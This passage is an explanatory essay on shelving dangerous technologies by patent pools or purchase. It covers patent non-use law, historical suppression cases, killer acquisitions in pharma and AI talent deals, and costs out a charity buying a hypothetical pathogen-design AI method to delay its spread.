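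An independent non-profit organisation could reduce the risk by owning the patents itself and offering every developer the same terms, since a single patent owner can usually choose whom to license. But it would have to persuade companies to hand over their patents, and if they arranged this among themselves, it might count as an agreement between competitors. Gathering more of the essential patents would make the pool more effective, but regulators would also examine it more closely. Congress could exempt the pool from antitrust law, but a Congress willing to do that could also forbid the listed methods directly, which would bind even companies that never joined the pool.

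## Buying a technology in order to shelve it

A patent pool needs many companies to cooperate, but a single buyer can acquire a dangerous method, or the company that owns it, and keep it out of use. This is called buying and shelving. Companies have usually done it to protect their profits, but a charity, a government or a cautious AI company might do it for safety.

Most unused technology is unused for ordinary reasons, such as working badly, costing too much to make or having no customers. Saunders and Levine (2004), in *Better, Faster, Cheaper*, therefore use "suppression" only when owners deliberately leave a patented technology unused, and refuse to license it, to stifle competition. A buyer worried about safety would have a different motive but depend on the same legal right to leave a patent unused.

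### The right not to use a patent

The leading case on this right is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Continental Paper Bag Company v. Eastern Paper Bag Company* (1908). Eastern owned a patent on a machine for folding paper bags but had never used it commercially. It sued Continental, whose own successful machines infringed the patent. Continental argued that Eastern made more money with its old machines, and that courts should not help an owner who leaves an invention unused. The court upheld the injunction against Continental because owners may use their property or not "without question of motive". It left open whether the public interest might justify refusing an injunction in another case.

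In *Special Equipment Co. v. Coe* (1945), the owner of a machine that prepared pears for canning wanted a separate patent on the machine without its splitting knife, so that nobody could copy the rest. An appeals court had refused, believing that the owner wanted only to block others. The U.S. Supreme Court found no evidence of a plan to suppress the invention and reversed. It also repeated that a patent remains valid even if its owner doesn't use it, and noted that Congress had often considered penalties for non-use without adopting them.

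Justice Douglas, dissenting, asked whether the owner of a patented cure for a dread disease could withhold it until the patent expired. He saw no difference in principle between that and any other suppression for private advantage. A well-meaning buyer of AI methods would also find his question hard to answer, since a method for designing pathogens might help scientists design vaccines.

Congress later wrote the owner's right into the patent statute. Under 35 U.S.C. § 271(d)(4), in the text published by GovInfo, a court cannot deny patent owners relief, or find them guilty of patent misuse, for having "refused to license or use any rights to the patent".

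### Limits in competition law

The statute does not settle every antitrust claim, even against an owner who acts alone. The U.S. Department of Justice contrasts two rulings on companies that refused to supply parts to independent repair firms. The Ninth Circuit accepted evidence that Kodak was using its patents as a pretext, while the Federal Circuit declined to consider the patent owner's motive in the other case.

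Competitors who agree to shelve a technology take a greater legal risk. Hovenkamp (2011) describes an alleged agreement between Philips and Sony not to license an unused patent on disc technology to third parties. In 2010 the Federal Circuit held that such an agreement would not count as misuse of Philips's other patents, but it did not decide whether the agreement would break antitrust law.

In the 1969 case against American carmakers, the Justice Department alleged that they had agreed not to compete over pollution controls, including when they bought patents from outside inventors, and had agreed on when to install the equipment. The delay was already failing by then, because in 1964 California had approved exhaust controls made by independent companies. That approval made such controls compulsory on new cars from the 1966 model year, and the carmakers then produced their own. The case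 ended in October 1969 with a settlement that banned such agreements and required the carmakers to license the shared patents free of charge.

If two leading AI companies jointly bought a method in order to shelve it, they could face a similar case. A charity that sells no AI products would face less legal risk, because it would have no product of its own to protect from competition.

### Documented cases and legends

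Saunders and Levine found about forty documented cases of suppression and related conduct, and studied twenty of them closely. The cases included every kind of invention, although Saunders and Levine had expected companies to suppress radical ones most often. Suppression seemed more likely in markets with few competitors, but they lacked the data to confirm it. The cases can't be used to estimate how common suppression is, because they come from lawsuits and published histories, and a completely successful attempt might leave no record.

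One of the best-documented cases is magnetic recording at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T. Engineers there built several steel-tape recorders, according to Recording History's *AT&T's Response*. By 1934 Clarence Hickman had built an answering machine that worked in limited field tests, but AT&T's managers abandoned commercial development. Company memoranda show that the managers feared customers would avoid the telephone for business negotiations, or for illegal and immoral conversations, if the other person might be recording. AT&T also wanted to keep outside devices off its network.

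According to Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, Hickman's research stayed hidden for more than sixty years, until the historian Mark Clark came across his notebook. Others developed the technology much sooner. German engineers demonstrated a tape recorder in 1935, and during the Second World War the US government paid two other American organisations to develop magnetic recorders for the military. After the war, AT&T's competitors sold them to consumers.

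Smithsonian Magazine reports that AT&T suppressed answering machines for more than half a century and barred other companies' devices from its telephone system. Regulators overturned that ban in 1968. AT&T could hold back a technology that other people already understood because it controlled the network that the technology needed. Buying an AI method gives the buyer no such control over competitors' computers.

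The table gives other cases from Saunders and Levine.

| Technology | What happened | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer-lasting light bulbs | An international cartel limited how long bulbs lasted | Patents expired and competitors entered the market |
| Fluorescent lamps | General Electric and Westinghouse delayed sales, partly because electricity companies feared lower demand | Sylvania began selling them in 1938 |
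| Santopour, an oil additive | Standard Oil obtained the patent rights and withdrew it to protect its own additive | No recorded end |
| A "safer" cigarette | Liggett & Myers abandoned it, partly because selling it would imply that other cigarettes were unsafe | The cigarette never went on sale |
| An electrical device for pain relief | Johnson & Johnson bought its maker, StimTech, then froze hiring and capped research spending | Other companies sold similar devices |

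Santopour and the StimTech device are the closest examples of buying a technology to shelve it, although Johnson & Johnson's motive was disputed. In most of the other cases, companies held back technology they had developed themselves. Liggett shelved its cigarette, but it had also patented the process, which revealed the research. The patent application reported fewer cancers in mice, and the press treated this as an admission that smoking causes cancer.

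Other stories have much weaker support. The claim that the drug company Amgen ignored a way to reduce doses of its anaemia drug comes from an unofficial remark by someone trying to license the invention. Saunders and Levine also repeat reports of miraculous fuel systems, including one without a carburettor that supposedly let a Ford Galaxie travel 100 miles on a gallon of petrol at 55 miles per hour.

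A rough calculation makes the Galaxie story hard to believe. A car that size needs at least 12 kilowatts to hold that speed, so 100 miles would take about 22 kilowatt-hours of work. A gallon of petrol contains about 34 kilowatt-hours, so the engine would have had to turn nearly two-thirds of the fuel's energy into motion. Ordinary petrol engines of the time managed about a quarter. The fuel system could not have worked as described, so no company needed to suppress it. Another story is that Exxon bought and buried a "momentum engine", which Saunders and Levine call a rumour.

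### Killer acquisitions

Better evidence comes from the drug industry, where Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, followed more than 16,000 projects from over 4,000 companies across about 25 years. They tracked each project even when its owner changed, so they could compare its progress before and after a takeover. If some buyers want to shelve competing drugs, they should abandon a newly acquired project more often when it threatens one of their own products.

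A project overlapped with the buyer's portfolio if the buyer had a drug that treated the same kind of condition by the same mechanism, such as another blood pressure drug that blocks calcium channels. After a takeover, overlapping projects were 23.4 per cent less likely to continue in a given year than projects bought by companies without an overlap. There was no such difference before the takeover. The drop was concentrated in markets with little competition and among buyers whose own patents had many years left, where a new rival would have cost the buyer most.

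Cunningham and colleagues then estimated how many purchases were killer acquisitions. After adjustment, 13.4 per cent of overlapping projects continued in a given year, compared with 17.5 per cent of other acquired projects. Suppose that a share *n* of overlapping purchases had the sole aim of killing the project, and that the remaining projects continued at the normal rate:

13.4 = (*n* × 0) + (1 − *n*) × 17.5

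This gives *n* = 23.4 per cent. Overlapping projects made up 22.7 per cent of all acquired projects, so about 5.3 per cent of acquisitions were killer acquisitions. Using the 19.9 per cent rate for projects that nobody bought raises the estimate to 7.4 per cent. The range corresponds to 46 to 63 killer acquisitions a year.

The data do not show what buyers intended, so the researchers tested other explanations. The result held for companies with only one drug, where the buyer could not have been choosing the best of several. Buyers did not reuse the acquired chemistry in later drugs. Nor did they pay less for overlapping companies, which they might have done if those companies were already failing. The researchers consider their estimates a lower bound. But the estimates could be too high if some buyers acquired a company for another reason and later dropped a drug that duplicated their own,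 because the data would look the same.

Questcor fits the pattern. It had a US monopoly on a type of hormone drug, bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor in 2013 and did not develop it. After the Federal Trade Commission took action, Questcor and its parent company agreed in 2017 to pay $100 million and to license the competitor to someone else. Many other deals may escape attention, because acquisitions of products that overlap with the buyer's own cluster just below the price at which buyers must notify the federal antitrust agencies.

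Cunningham and colleagues caution that technology companies may differ from drug companies, because software has weaker patent protection and buyers often want a company's staff. *Mergers in the digital economy* (2021), by Gautier and Lamesch, supports that caution. It examined 175 acquisitions by Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft between 2015 and 2017 and identified only one possible killer acquisition, although the buyers closed most of the acquired products. The buyers mostly seemed to want the technology or the people for their own products. A discontinued app is therefore poor evidence that its new owner wanted to suppress the technology.

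### AI deals for staff and licences

Large AI companies sometimes hire a start-up's founders and researchers, and pay for a licence to its technology, without buying the company.

| Deal | Reported price | What happened to the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | It kept its models and turned to business customers |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | It kept running its chatbot service |
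| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of it within days |

All three deals had non-exclusive licences, so each start-up could keep using its technology and license it to others. The deals gave the larger companies more expertise but did not take any technology out of use. A buyer who wanted to shelve a method would need an exclusive licence or full ownership, as well as the staff.

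This kind of deal does not always avoid merger law either. Britain's competition authority treated the Inflection deal as a merger, though it cleared the deal in September 2024.

Buyers also cannot count on keeping the people they pay for. Google's deal with Character.AI brought back Noam Shazeer, who moved to OpenAI less than two years later. Among drug companies, Cunningham and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the acquired companies' inventors moved to the buyer, while the rest went to other firms.

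### What a buyer would acquire

Suppose a charity offers to buy the Californian laboratory and shelve its method for training models to design pathogens.

| Asset | What the charity could do | What would remain outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, if the laboratory has any | Sue people who use the method in countries that granted one | The published description, and users it cannot detect |
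| Code and research notes | Lock them away and sue anyone who steals them | Copies that already left, and new code written by others |
| Model weights | Delete them or keep them under guard | Every copy that someone has downloaded or stolen |
| Staff contracts | Give the researchers other work and enforce their duty of confidentiality | What they remember, and their freedom to resign |

Weights that the laboratory never released are the easiest asset to contain, because the charity could delete every copy. The method is harder to contain because, even if all forty employees stayed, the purchase would secure no commitment from the two who had already left.

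California bars contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, but makes an exception for those who sell their shares in a business. A full purchase could therefore keep the laboratory's founders from competing for a time. It would not bind ordinary researchers in the same way, and in a deal for staff and a licence, the founders might not sell any shares. The charity could offer people bonuses to stay, but a competitor could offer them more.

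### The price of a delay

Suppose the charity pays $200 million and another laboratory finds the method 0.2 years later, or after about ten weeks. The cost per year of delay is the price divided by the length of the delay:

$200 million ÷ 0.2 years = $1 billion per year

In the earlier model of rediscovery, the average wait was 0.2 years when ten groups were searching. With a single competitor, it was two years, and the same purchase would cost only $100 million per year of delay. Buying a method is therefore much better value when few other people could find it.

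If there is a 50 per cent chance that the method has already leaked, the expected delay falls to 0.1 years and the cost doubles to $2 billion per year of delay. If the charity also buys each rediscovery at the same price, and a new group always replaces the one that sold, it would need about five purchases a year. Later sellers would probably ask for more, knowing that the earlier purchases were worthless without theirs.

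Whether $1 billion is too much depends on the danger. If the method would add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster costing $100 billion, delaying it by a year would prevent $1 billion in expected harm, and the purchase would break even. The purchase could be worth more if defenders used the time to prepare vaccines or better screening for dangerous DNA orders, or less if shelving the method also delayed useful medicines.

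Antitrust review could use up some of the delay. US buyers generally have to notify the antitrust agencies of purchases above roughly $130 million, then wait 30 days before completing the deal. The wait is about two-fifths of the ten weeks, though the laboratory could keep the method secret in the meantime.

### Paying for dangerous methods

People have a reason to look for dangerous methods if they expect someone to pay for them. Suppose a search costs $20 million and has a one-in-five chance of success. If a buyer will pay $200 million, the expected payment is $40 million, so a search that would otherwise lose money becomes profitable.

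Economists have raised the same problem with takeovers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a model in which a company enters a market because an established company may buy it out. They also warn that the hope of a takeover could lead inventors to copy existing drugs instead of developing new ones. A takeover encourages more invention only if it pays the seller more than the project would otherwise be worth. A charity that pays the commercial price for a useful training method may therefore add little incentive to invent more. But a method whose only use is to make pathogens has no lawful market, so any payment for it is an extra reward.

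Software flaws already have a market of this kind. In 2019 the broker Zerodium publicly offered up to $2.5 million for a way to break into Android phones. Its customers wanted to use the flaws rather than shelve them, but a researcher looking for income has the same reason to search for flaws in both cases.

If the purchases were secret, fewer people would learn that developing a dangerous technology can lead to a buyout. But the laboratory's investors and staff would know where the money came from, and some of them might start another company. Secrecy would also make abuse harder to detect, since an AI company could buy and shelve a competitor's product and call it a safety measure.

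Buying only rarely would also weaken the incentive to search. If the team in the example expected only a one-in-four chance that the charity would buy, the expected payment would fall to $10 million and the search would no longer be profitable. But the charity would then have to leave some dangerous methods unbought. It would want to buy the most dangerous ones, which might encourage people to look for those.

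A government could pay researchers for their time instead of buying their discoveries. From 1994 the United States, the European Union, Japan and others funded civilian research by former Soviet weapons scientists through a centre in Moscow. The scientists already had the dangerous knowledge, so the funding gave outsiders little reason to acquire it. A government that tried this with AI researchers would have to compete with the salaries offered by many other employers.

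A government could also limit the price to the cost of the research. The team in the example would then recover its $20 million only if it succeeded, so nobody would start the search just to collect the payment. But a laboratory with a valuable method would refuse such an offer. The government could force it to sell, but it would then be relying on its power to forbid the method, and the payment would only compensate the owner.
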